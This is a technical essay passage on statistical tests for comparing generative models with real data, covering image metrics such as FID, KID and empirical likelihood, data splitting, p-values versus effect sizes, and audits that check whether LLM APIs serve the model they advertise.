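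Chen's result is consistent with that of Ramdas and colleagues because the KL divergence in his simulation grows with the dimension, from about 0.001 in 10 dimensions to about 0.2 in 2,048. Real image features are correlated, so 2,048 of them provide less independent evidence than 2,048 separate normal variables, and the gain would be smaller.

The statistic also has to respond to changes in spread. With 100 dimensions and a 5% shrinkage, Chen's kernel test had a power of 0.50 with 20 vectors per sample and 0.99 with 100. With 1,000 vectors, FID used as a test had a power of 0.75, and KID had a power of 0.08, barely above its false-alarm rate.

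Chen also repeated his eight controlled departures on CIFAR-10 features with 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and 50, 200 and 600 images per sample, for 72 combinations in total. ZID reached at least 80% of the highest power in 63 of them, compared with 28 for Density, the next best, and 11 for FID. He chose the strength of the departure separately for each combination, so the results compare methods at a given dimension but don't show whether testing gets harder as dimensions are added.

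A generator that loses variety throughout its output, as under strong guidance, resembles the shrinkage case. One that omits a single kind of butterfly is closer to the shifted-feature case, and a test on 2,048 features could easily miss the omission.

### Real generators with 1,000 images per side

Wang and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 test images with samples from four generators: ScoreSDE, a diffusion model; 1-Rectified Flow, which moves noise to images along nearly straight paths; MeanFlow, which makes an image in one step; and StyleGAN-XL, a GAN. Each test used 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. The tests that train a network or classifier used half of the images for training and half for testing.

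The table gives the percentage of runs in which each test rejected equality at level 0.05. The first row is an FID with standardized image processing, computed from 10,000 generated images. The last column compares two sets of real photographs.

| Test | ScoreSDE | Rectified Flow | MeanFlow | StyleGAN-XL | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 6.48 | 7.38 | 7.48 | 6.29 | n/a |
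| ZF2ST, trained to maximize SNR | 32 | 40 | 60 | 36 | 99.5 |
| ZF2ST, trained by regression | 10 | 17 | 35 | 23 | 99.8 |
| MMD-FUSE | 17 | 27 | 79 | 18 | 94 |
| MMDAgg | 15 | 15 | 75 | 22 | 86 |
| Deep-kernel test | 9 | 8 | 28 | 15 | 83 |
| AutoTST (automated model choice) | 11 | 9 | 16 | 27 | 78 |
| C2ST, raw classifier output | 8 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 43 |
| C2ST, classifier accuracy | 7 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 40 |

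With 1,000 images in each sample, even the most powerful test missed ScoreSDE's flaws about two-thirds of the time. The classifier tests rejected ScoreSDE and Rectified Flow at rates only slightly above their false-alarm rates, so a non-rejection from one of them alone would be almost no evidence about either generator.

ZF2ST had the highest power on every generator except MeanFlow, where MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg, which use fixed kernels and all 1,000 images, did better. MMD-FUSE rejected MeanFlow about three times as often as Rectified Flow, although their FIDs are almost the same. One-step generation may leave a difference that a standard kernel picks up easily, but Wang and colleagues don't examine what it is.

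StyleGAN-XL has the lowest FID of the four, yet all eight tests rejected it more often than ScoreSDE. This is fairly weak evidence that the tests detect something FID misses, because the two FIDs differ by only 0.19, and ZF2ST's powers of 32% for ScoreSDE and 36% for StyleGAN-XL each have a standard error of more than 5 points. AutoTST shows a clearer gap, with a power of 11% for ScoreSDE and 27% for StyleGAN-XL.

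We can use the power formula for ZF2ST to estimate how many images it would need for 80% power. Its 32% power with 500 held-out pairs corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.053. At that ratio, it would need about 2,200 held-out pairs, or 4,400 images per side if half are used for training. The real requirement is probably lower, because a network trained on 2,200 images per side should learn a better signal than one trained on 500.

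### Real photographs that are easier to tell apart

CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,021 photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating the collection process for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues compared it with CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images from each set for training and 1,021 for testing. Both versions of ZF2ST rejected the hypothesis that the two sets come from the same distribution almost every time, and even the weakest test rejected it in 40% of runs.

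The larger sample explains only part of the contrast with the generators. At the signal-to-noise ratio implied by a power of 99.5%, ZF2ST would still reject about 90% of the time with 500 held-out pairs, if a network trained on fewer images performed as well. At least by these tests' measure, a modern generator trained on CIFAR-10 can evidently be closer to CIFAR-10 than a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure. The results apply more to this particular set of photographs than to the procedure, because the repeated runs had to reuse the same 2,021 images.

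Distinguishing ImageNet from ImageNetV2 was harder. With 2,000 images per side, ZF2ST rejected 64% of the time, the deep-kernel test 11% and the classifier tests 6%. ZF2ST's network has only 5,763 parameters, while the networks in the other tests have more than 700,000. When Wang and colleagues gave the other tests a network like ZF2ST's, the deep-kernel test got worse and the better classifier test reached 13%. ZF2ST's advantage therefore seems to come from its training objective, not its network's size or design.

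### Enclosing a point in 2,048 dimensions

Empirical likelihood has an additional problem, because it needs the model's average to lie inside the convex hull of the real images' features. Wendel's theorem, from 1962, gives the probability that this happens in an idealized case. Suppose N images have a continuous distribution in d dimensions that is symmetric about the target, so that each image is as likely to be at any position as at the mirror-image position on the other side. Then

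P(the hull contains the target) = P(at least d heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses)

The target is outside the hull exactly when some plane through it leaves every image on the same side. Because of the symmetry, we can fix a line through the target for each image and toss a coin to decide which side of the target the image falls on. Wendel counted the outcomes that leave all the images on one side of some plane. There are always 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + … + C(N−1, d−1)] of them out of 2ᴺ, where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the probability that the target is outside the hull, which equals the probability of fewer than d heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses.

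In one dimension, the theorem reduces to the probability that N points don't all fall on the same side of the target. In 2,048 dimensions, it gives:

| Real images | Chance that the hull contains the target |
|---|---|
| 1,300 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 50% |
| 4,200 | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

A one-sample test that matches all 2,048 feature averages can't work on a single ImageNet class, even for a perfect generator. As the number of images N grows, the test goes from almost never working to almost always working over a range of only a few hundred images around N = 2d, where d is the number of features.

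Real features aren't symmetric, and a generator's average is never exactly at the centre of the real distribution, both of which make the condition harder to meet. Wagner and Welzl proved in 2001 that no continuous distribution gives a higher probability of meeting it than Wendel's symmetric case.

Weighting both samples roughly halves the number of real images needed. The convex hulls of the two samples fail to meet exactly when a plane separates the real images from the generated ones. Cover's 1965 counting argument shows that, if the two distributions are equal, the chance of such a plane falls to one half when the samples together contain about 4,100 images. Split equally, that would require about 2,050 real images, still more than an ImageNet class has.

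The CIFAR-10 results of Ravuri and colleagues show that a generator can fail the condition even when there are plenty of images. They used 10,000 test images and 1,024 witness points, which makes Wendel's probability practically 1. With one-sample KGEL and empirical likelihood, 11 of the 13 generator settings they scored still got an infinite score. The other two were StyleGAN2-ADA (1.63) and a diffusion model, DDPM (1.72). The 11 failed because their averages were too far from the real ones. Dimension alone doesn't explain the failures, since the same test gave real training images a score of 1.20.

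Exponential tilting gave the eleven failures finite scores, between 9.3 and 13.8. Their averages were probably just inside or just outside the hull, because an average has almost no chance of landing exactly on its edge. The limit on λ, beyond which Ravuri and colleagues report an infinite score, applies only to empirical likelihood. The tilting scores also rank the models oddly. NVAE, a variational autoencoder, scored 11.1 and so looks better than a Progressive GAN, which scored 13.8. With weights on both samples, the GAN did better, scoring 1.51 and 1.68 against the autoencoder's 3.16 and 3.51.

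### Ways to get a finite answer

The simplest remedy is to impose fewer conditions. For single ImageNet classes, Ravuri and colleagues used 256 witness points with about 1,300 images, and in Wendel's case the hull would then contain the target almost every time. But a test with fewer conditions detects fewer differences, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments 64 witness points gave less accurate weights than 1,024. Rotating the features with principal component analysis doesn't change the hull condition if one keeps all the components, and Ravuri and colleagues did this only to speed up the calculation. Dropping components would make the hull condition easier to meet, but the test then couldn't detect any difference in the dropped directions.

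Jiahua Chen, Variyath and Abraham proposed adjusted empirical likelihood in 2008. It adds one artificial data point on the far side of the target:

m₍ₙ₊₁₎ = −a m̄, with a = max(1, ½ log n)

where m̄ is the average of the real images' features minus c. The target is now always between the real average and the artificial point, so a solution exists for any c.

In the earlier example of five cats (feature value 1) and five dogs (value 0), one garbled picture moved the model's average to 1.1, outside the hull. Here m̄ is −0.6 and a is 1.15, which puts the artificial point at a feature value of 1.79. The best weights are 0.08 for each cat, 0.04 for each dog and 0.39 for the artificial point. The test statistic is finite, at 6.1, but the largest weight is on the artificial point, which doesn't correspond to a real image.

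In high dimensions, the adjustment can also make rejection impossible, however bad the generator is. If the artificial point gets a weight of 1/(a + 1) and the real images share the rest equally, the moment condition holds for every c, so the statistic can't exceed its value at those weights. With 1,300 images that value is about 626, but the 5% chi-square threshold for 2,048 conditions is 2,154.

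The Euclidean likelihood avoids the hull condition by allowing negative weights. Ravuri and colleagues describe it as always finite, but this holds only with more images than features. With 1,300 images in 2,048 dimensions, every weighted average lies in a flat region of at most 1,299 dimensions, even if weights can be negative. The model's average would almost surely lie outside that region.

With more images, the statistic exists but does not follow the chi-square distribution. Suppose the features are normal, the real sample has 10,000 images and the model's average is exactly right. The Euclidean statistic is then Hotelling's T² up to a constant. T² would average about 2,576, well above the chi-square threshold of 2,154, because the estimated covariance matrix is unreliable with so many features. The chi-square test would therefore reject the model almost every time, even though its average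 is right. Permutation calibration corrects the threshold but takes much more computation.

### What the features leave out

A test on features can't detect differences that the network discards, so its power can depend on the choice of network.

ZID's false-alarm rate stayed near or below its nominal level when the feature network changed. Chen tested pairs of real samples from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class collection, using features from Inception and from DINO. At a nominal 5%, the false-alarm rates were between 2.8% and 5.4% across the four combinations of dataset and network.

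Chen also compared the power of the two networks on CIFAR-10 with 200 images per sample. He shrank the features, added noise to them, shifted them, and removed classes. With both networks, ZID's power rose as each change got stronger. At the strengths he highlights, the best tests were the same for both networks: Density for added noise, KID for the shift, and FID for missing classes. For these broad changes, the choice of network seems to matter less than the choice of test. The evidence is limited because Chen made the first three changes directly to the features, so neither network could have discarded the information needed to detect them.

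FID shows the same weakness with both Inception and DINO features. Chen drew vectors from a Gaussian fitted to the reference features and compared their FID with that of held-out real images, using 2,500 vectors and 128 dimensions. The Gaussian vectors scored 1.16 with Inception features and 33.9 with DINO features, while the real images scored 2.52 and 76.5.

Using raw pixels avoids having to choose a network, and Wang and colleagues did this for all their image comparisons. But a 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 values, and resizing discards information. Wang and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs to that size, so their test could not detect differences in fine texture that the shrinking removed.

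Neither pixels nor learned features always give the more sensitive test. In the PQMass experiment with noisy ImageNet images, a test on pixels detected noise that hardly changed a score based on DINOv2 features. StyleGAN-XL may also have flaws that are easier to detect in pixels than in Inception features. Its discriminator uses networks pretrained on ImageNet, so training could bring its images closer to real ones in Inception's features than in their pixels. Wang and colleagues didn't run their tests on Inception features, so their results can't show whether this happens.

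A researcher can also combine several representations in one test, in the same way as several kernels, after choosing them in advance.

### The price of splitting the data

Cover's argument also explains why trained tests need held-out images. In 2,048 dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate two samples from the same distribution perfectly if they contain fewer than about 4,000 images in total.

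In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, English and colleagues measured how much power tests lose when images are set aside. One benchmark, Blob, has nine clusters in two dimensions, and the two distributions differ only in how the coordinates vary together within the clusters. The other uses small images of handwritten digits with five differences of increasing difficulty, and its column below shows results for the third. The table gives the power at level 0.05 over 1,000 runs.

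| Test | Use of the data | Blob, 270 per side | Digits, 200 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained test on blends of the samples | All for testing | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| MMD-FUSE | All for testing | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| MMDAgg | All for testing | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Random-forest classifier | Half for training | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| AutoTST | Half for training | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Gaussian MMD, best bandwidth on half | Half for choosing | 0.39 | 0.09 |
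| Gaussian MMD, best bandwidth on extra data | All for testing, plus as many again for choosing | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian MMD, median bandwidth | All for testing | 0.07 | 0.08 |

On Blob, choosing the bandwidth on separate data instead of on half the sample raised the power from 0.39 to 0.85. This comparison overstates the loss of power from splitting, because the test with separate data had twice as much data. The median bandwidth did poorly because the median distance spans several clusters, while the distributions differ within each cluster.

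On the digits, the classifiers did better than a single Gaussian kernel even though they tested on only half the images. Training on the other half can therefore improve a test more than losing those images weakens it. The combined kernels did better still without any training.

A suitable network can reverse that last result. In the path-based experiments, English and colleagues gave every method the same total amount of data, so MMDAgg used all of it for testing and the trained tests used half. On the ten-dimensional mixtures with 4,000 samples per side, MMDAgg had a power of 0.70 and the best trained test had 0.96. With 1,000 per side, the figures were 0.12 and 0.24. When they replaced a tenth of the images of handwritten 3s with 8s, their best trained test had a power of 0.67, using 200 images per side for training and 200 for testing.

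These benchmarks are small and simple compared with ImageNet. The generator results are more relevant to image evaluation, and there the answer was mixed.

### Computing time

Kernel tests compare every pair of images, so the computation grows with the square of the sample size. With 1,000 images per side there are about 2 million pairs. With 50,000 per side, the usual number for FID, there are about 5 billion, and storing the full table of similarities would take about 40 gigabytes. MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg repeat the work for each kernel. The untrained test on blends also compares every real image with every generated one, and its computation is multiplied by the number of random points it uses to estimate its statistic.

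ZF2ST's computation grows only linearly with the number of images once its network is trained. For images, Wang and colleagues train the network for 2,000 steps and then run it four times per held-out pair.

For empirical-likelihood tests, the number of conditions matters more than the number of images. Ravuri and colleagues report running times of about 25 to 245 seconds per ImageNet model, excluding the time to compute features or check the hull condition. For real training images, KGEL2 with exponential tilting took 146 seconds.

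That is acceptable for a single score, but a p-value from 499 shuffles would require solving the problem again for each one. At 146 seconds per solve, this would take about 20 hours per model on one machine, although the shuffles can run in parallel. Ravuri and colleagues report scores and weights for their generators without p-values.

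## What a rejection, a pass or a ranking says about a model

A generator's network has a fixed number of parameters and learns from a limited set of images, so its distribution never matches the real one exactly. A test is consistent if its power approaches 1 as the samples grow, whatever the difference between the distributions. Such a test will reject every generator once there are enough images. The flow-based test of Wang and colleagues failed to reject ScoreSDE about two-thirds of the time with 500 held-out pairs. At the same signal-to-noise ratio, that rate would fall to about 2% with 5,000 pairs.

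### The same flaw at two sample sizes

Suppose half of all real images show cats and a model makes 52% cats. If exactly half of the *n* reference images are cats, matching the model's share means raising the weight of every cat by 4% and lowering the weight of every other image by 4%. The empirical likelihood statistic is then

−2 log R = −n log(1.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.0016n

With 1,000 reference images, the statistic is 1.6 and p is about 0.2, so the test doesn't reject. With 10,000 images, the statistic is 16 and p is below 0.0001, so the test rejects, although the model is equally wrong in both cases. The p-value depends on the sample size as well as the size of the flaw, so it can't serve as a measure of quality.

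The divergence per image does not have this problem. It is about 0.0012 bits at either sample size, which gives a score of 1.0008, where 1.0 is ideal.

A confidence interval is even more informative. Owen first used empirical likelihood to build such intervals, by collecting all the values that the test would not reject. In the cat example, the 95% interval for the real share of cats is 46.9% to 53.1% with 1,000 images and 49.0% to 51.0% with 10,000. The narrower interval excludes the model's 52%, but it also shows that the model's share is only one to three points too high. Whether an error of that size matters depends on what the images are for.

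### Measuring the size of a flaw

Sharief and colleagues raised this objection in 2026 against PQMass, the test that counts images in regions. They consider its p-value unsuitable for comparing models because it falls as the samples grow, even if the difference between the distributions stays the same. In the cat example with two regions, one for cats and one for everything else, the χ² statistic would average about 1.8 with 1,000 images in each sample and 9 with 10,000. The objection applies equally to the p-values of the other tests.

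Their alternative, Mira, is a score for models that generate images to match a label or other condition. For each real image, the model generates N images with the same label. Mira then picks a random centre and draws a ball around it that just reaches one more generated image. If n of the N images fall inside the ball, the score is (n + 1)/(N + 2) when the real image is also inside and (N − n + 1)/(N + 2) when it is outside. With many generated images, the average score is about 2/3 if the model is right, and it approaches 1/2 if real and generated images never overlap. Averaging over more real images makes the result more precise without shifting its expected value. But a wrong model can also average 2/3, so a good Mira score doesn't establish that the real and generated distributions are equal.

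Older scores can also measure the size of a flaw, if the researcher accounts for sample size. For FID, using the same number of images for every model may not be enough, because the bias can differ between models. In one simulation by Bińkowski and colleagues with 2,048 features, FID reliably ranked two models in the wrong order with 50,000 samples. The estimates varied so little from one set of samples to the next that a researcher could easily have mistaken them for the true values.

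The power of a test at a fixed sample size can also serve as a rough measure. Converting the powers of Wang and colleagues' test into signal-to-noise ratios gives 0.053 for ScoreSDE, 0.058 for StyleGAN-XL, 0.063 for Rectified Flow and 0.084 for MeanFlow. Once a network is trained, its ratio doesn't depend on the number of test images, but it does depend on how well the network learned, so the ratios are comparable only if the training samples were the same size.

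### Which of two models is closer

People who choose between models usually want to know which one is closer to the data. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, turned this into a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that model A is at least as close to the real distribution as model B, measured by MMD. Let D_A and D_B be the estimated squared MMDs between each model's images and the same reference images. The statistic is

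z = (D_A − D_B) / √(V_A + V_B − 2C)

where V_A and V_B are the variances of the two estimates and C is their covariance. If z is above 1.645, the test concludes at level 0.05 that B is closer.

The covariance matters because both estimates use the same reference images. An unusual set of reference images tends to make both models look worse, and much of that error cancels in the difference. Suppose D_A is 0.030 and D_B is 0.024, each with a standard error of 0.004. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.6, z is 1.68 and the test favours B. If they were independent, z would be 1.06. Bounliphone and colleagues confirmed in simulations that splitting the reference sample in half to make the estimates independent reduces the test's power.

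The relative test assumes that neither model matches the data exactly. An ordinary two-sample test has the null hypothesis that the model does match exactly, which is almost certainly false for a generator. The relative test also needs its assumption because the estimated MMD follows a normal distribution in large samples only when the two distributions differ.

Bounliphone and colleagues tried the test on variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images into a few numbers and to generate images from such numbers. When two autoencoders differed only in the number of training images, the test tended to favor the one trained on more. In five comparisons between architectures, its results always matched the autoencoders' likelihood bounds, and in four they also matched the accuracy of a digit classifier built on the models' internal features. In the fifth, where they didn't match the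 classifier's accuracy, the two accuracies were only 0.3 points apart.

The evidence from a second family of models, generative moment matching networks, is more mixed. The researchers trained 48 of them and compared them in pairs on four design choices, and only about 3% of the tests were inconclusive. For three choices, the test usually favored the option with the higher average likelihood. For the fourth, the number of autoencoder layers, it favored fewer layers, although the average likelihood was slightly higher with more. The likelihood error bars overlap widely, so this disagreement is not a clear failure of the test.

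KID is an MMD, so the relative test applies to it. Bińkowski and colleagues used the test to decide when to lower a GAN's learning rate. On most of their datasets, every 2,000 steps they compared the current generator with the one from 20,000 steps earlier. If the current generator was not significantly closer to the real images in three consecutive tests, they halved the learning rate. With the test, they did not have to choose how large an improvement in KID should count.

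With enough images, the relative test will also give a significant result for almost any two models, so a paper should still report D_A and D_B. The result also depends on the kernel and features used to measure which model is closer. With KID's cubic kernel, a generator that outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability and one that outputs a standard normal distribution would be equally close to standard normal data.

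### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

In some settings the two distributions can be equal. Many companies offer language models through an API, a service that receives prompts from a program and sends back replies. If a provider runs a model's published weights with the stated settings, its replies have exactly the same distribution as those of a copy that the user runs. A rejection therefore suggests that the provider changed something, for example by quantizing the model (storing its weights less precisely) to save money.

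Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used MMD to check for such changes. Their kernel compares only replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or part of one). In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. They then tested four of Meta's Llama models from nine providers in the summer of 2024, and the test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model from one provider).

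Even here, requiring exact equality with a single reference is too strict. Providers commonly run models with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and Gao and colleagues did not want to flag this, so they flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed significantly from both versions. This controls the false-alarm rate but loses some power.

They also reported the size of each difference, which is much more useful to a customer than a small p-value. On one task, the MMD between Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B and the published model was 0.03, about the same as between the published model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

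Later audits deal with harder cases. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that substitutes another model for only some requests, so its outputs differ less from those of the promised model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for the many legitimate ways honest providers serve the same model. Its audit met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 plain honest endpoints and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests.

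### What a pass leaves open

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked Gao and colleagues' test on endpoints they had built. Three served the advertised model and three secretly served another. The test wrongly flagged the first three 4.67% of the time and wrongly passed the other three 18.67% of the time.

They also applied it to "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. On competition mathematics problems, three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash all passed. On medical exam questions, the same three answered only about 37% correctly, compared with 83.82% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut its reasoning short to save money. A pass applies only to the prompts tested, and the researchers warn against treating it as proof of faithful service.

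A pass is also weak evidence if the test had little power, as with the 1,000-image comparisons of CIFAR-10 generators. Researchers can address this by working out which flaws the test would have detected. *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (2025) uses a similar method to compare tests, distorting a generator by increasing amounts and recording the smallest distortion that each test detects. In the cat example, a test on 1,000 reference images reaches 80% power only if the model's share of cats is wrong by about 4.4 percentage points. With 10,000 images, the figure is 1.4 points. Researchers could report this figure alongside a pass.

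Testing more images doesn't help detect copying. If a generator returned random CIFAR-10 training images, we would expect about ten repeated pairs among 1,000 of them, but they would otherwise be an ordinary sample of real photographs. A test against held-out photographs would reject them hardly more often than its false-alarm rate. In the KGEL comparison of ImageNet generators, a generator that copied the training images would have had the best score on every test.

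In *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020), Meehan and colleagues test for copying with three samples: the training images, held-out real images and generated images. They measure how far each held-out and generated image is from the training set. If the model doesn't copy, a random generated image should be closer to the training set than a random held-out one about half the time. If it is closer much more often than that, it's a sign of copying.

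Poor images in one part of the distribution can hide copying in another. Suppose 20% of the generated images are near-copies, always closer to the training set than held-out images are, and the other 80% are poor enough to be closer only 37.5% of the time. The overall share that is closer is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. Meehan and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the images into clusters and testing each one. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) objects that a model might copy in regions that no clustering would isolate, and offers an algorithm that detects copying given enough data.

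*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein et al., 2023) found that generators memorize some CIFAR-10 training images, and that none of the existing scores could distinguish memorization from other problems, such as underfitting.

### Rejections caused by image processing

A test compares image files, which researchers often resize or compress first. Shrinking an image properly requires averaging neighbouring pixels. Otherwise fine detail turns into false patterns, an effect called aliasing. If a picture has alternating black and white columns one pixel wide, its half-size version should be grey, but keeping every second column makes it entirely black or entirely white.

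*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) reports that common software resizes images incorrectly and that the errors can change FID considerably. JPEG compression, which viewers barely notice, also changes FID. If the real training images were compressed, compressing the generated ones can improve their FID.

These differences are real, so collecting more images only makes a rejection more certain. But if one program shrank the photographs and another shrank the generated images, the rejection may have nothing to do with the generator. Researchers can check for this by splitting one set of photographs in half, running each half through a different program, and testing the halves against each other. The halves must contain different photographs because a permutation test assumes independent samples. Researchers could also follow Gao and colleagues and reject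 a generator only if its images differ from the reference sample under every acceptable way of processing it.

Räisä and colleagues argue that a good metric should ignore changes that don't affect quality, such as small shifts or rotations of an image. Given enough samples, a consistent test on pixels will detect any change that alters the distribution, even if the change doesn't affect quality. Testing on features that ignore small shifts would solve that problem, but the same features may also ignore flaws that matter.

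### Whether the differences matter

Räisä and colleagues would accept a metric if it measures something of practical interest, helps explain how the real and generated data differ, or tracks a target that is impractical to measure directly, such as human ratings. There is a good case that implied weights help explain the differences, but the evidence on the other two criteria is less encouraging.

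Stein and colleagues compared 17 metrics with human judgements of realism, and none correlated strongly with them. People found images from diffusion models the most realistic, but FID did not reflect this. Stein and colleagues attribute this partly to the Inception features and recommend DINOv2 features instead. They studied scores, and I know of no comparable study of tests or implied weights.

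A distributional test can disagree with human viewers without being wrong, because someone who judges one image at a time can't see that 52% of a model's images are cats, or that it never makes swarms of butterflies. Human ratings are a good standard for the realism of single images but a poor one for variety and proportions.

For some purposes, it is better to check whether the generated images are useful. In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) train a classifier on real data, then add either generated data or the same amount of new real data. Their Utility score is the improvement from the generated data divided by the improvement from the new real data. They also measure Similarity, which is high when real and generated examples of the same class are mixed among each other's nearest neighbours.

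In a controlled experiment, replacing more and more of the generated data with copies of the training set raised Similarity but lowered Utility, because the copies gave the classifier no new information. Changing only the labels also lowered Utility, but it did not consistently change the results of a classifier trained to tell real from generated data.

Among the CIFAR-10 generators compared, Transformer2D had the highest Utility but ranked fourth on both FID and KID. A small StyleGAN2 ranked third on both and had a Utility of zero. So at least in this comparison, being closer to the real distribution by FID and KID didn't make a generator more useful for training.

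However, Utility depends heavily on the classifier. Simionescu and Costa set a minimum for each score, allowing for sampling error. In their controlled experiments, Utility fell below this minimum in half of the runs with Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple classifier, and in none of the runs with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

Gao and colleagues found a closer link between distance and usefulness for language models. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two versions of a model explained about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies. Some exceptions were pairs in which both versions almost always failed, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. Their replies were therefore far apart even though their accuracies were nearly the same.
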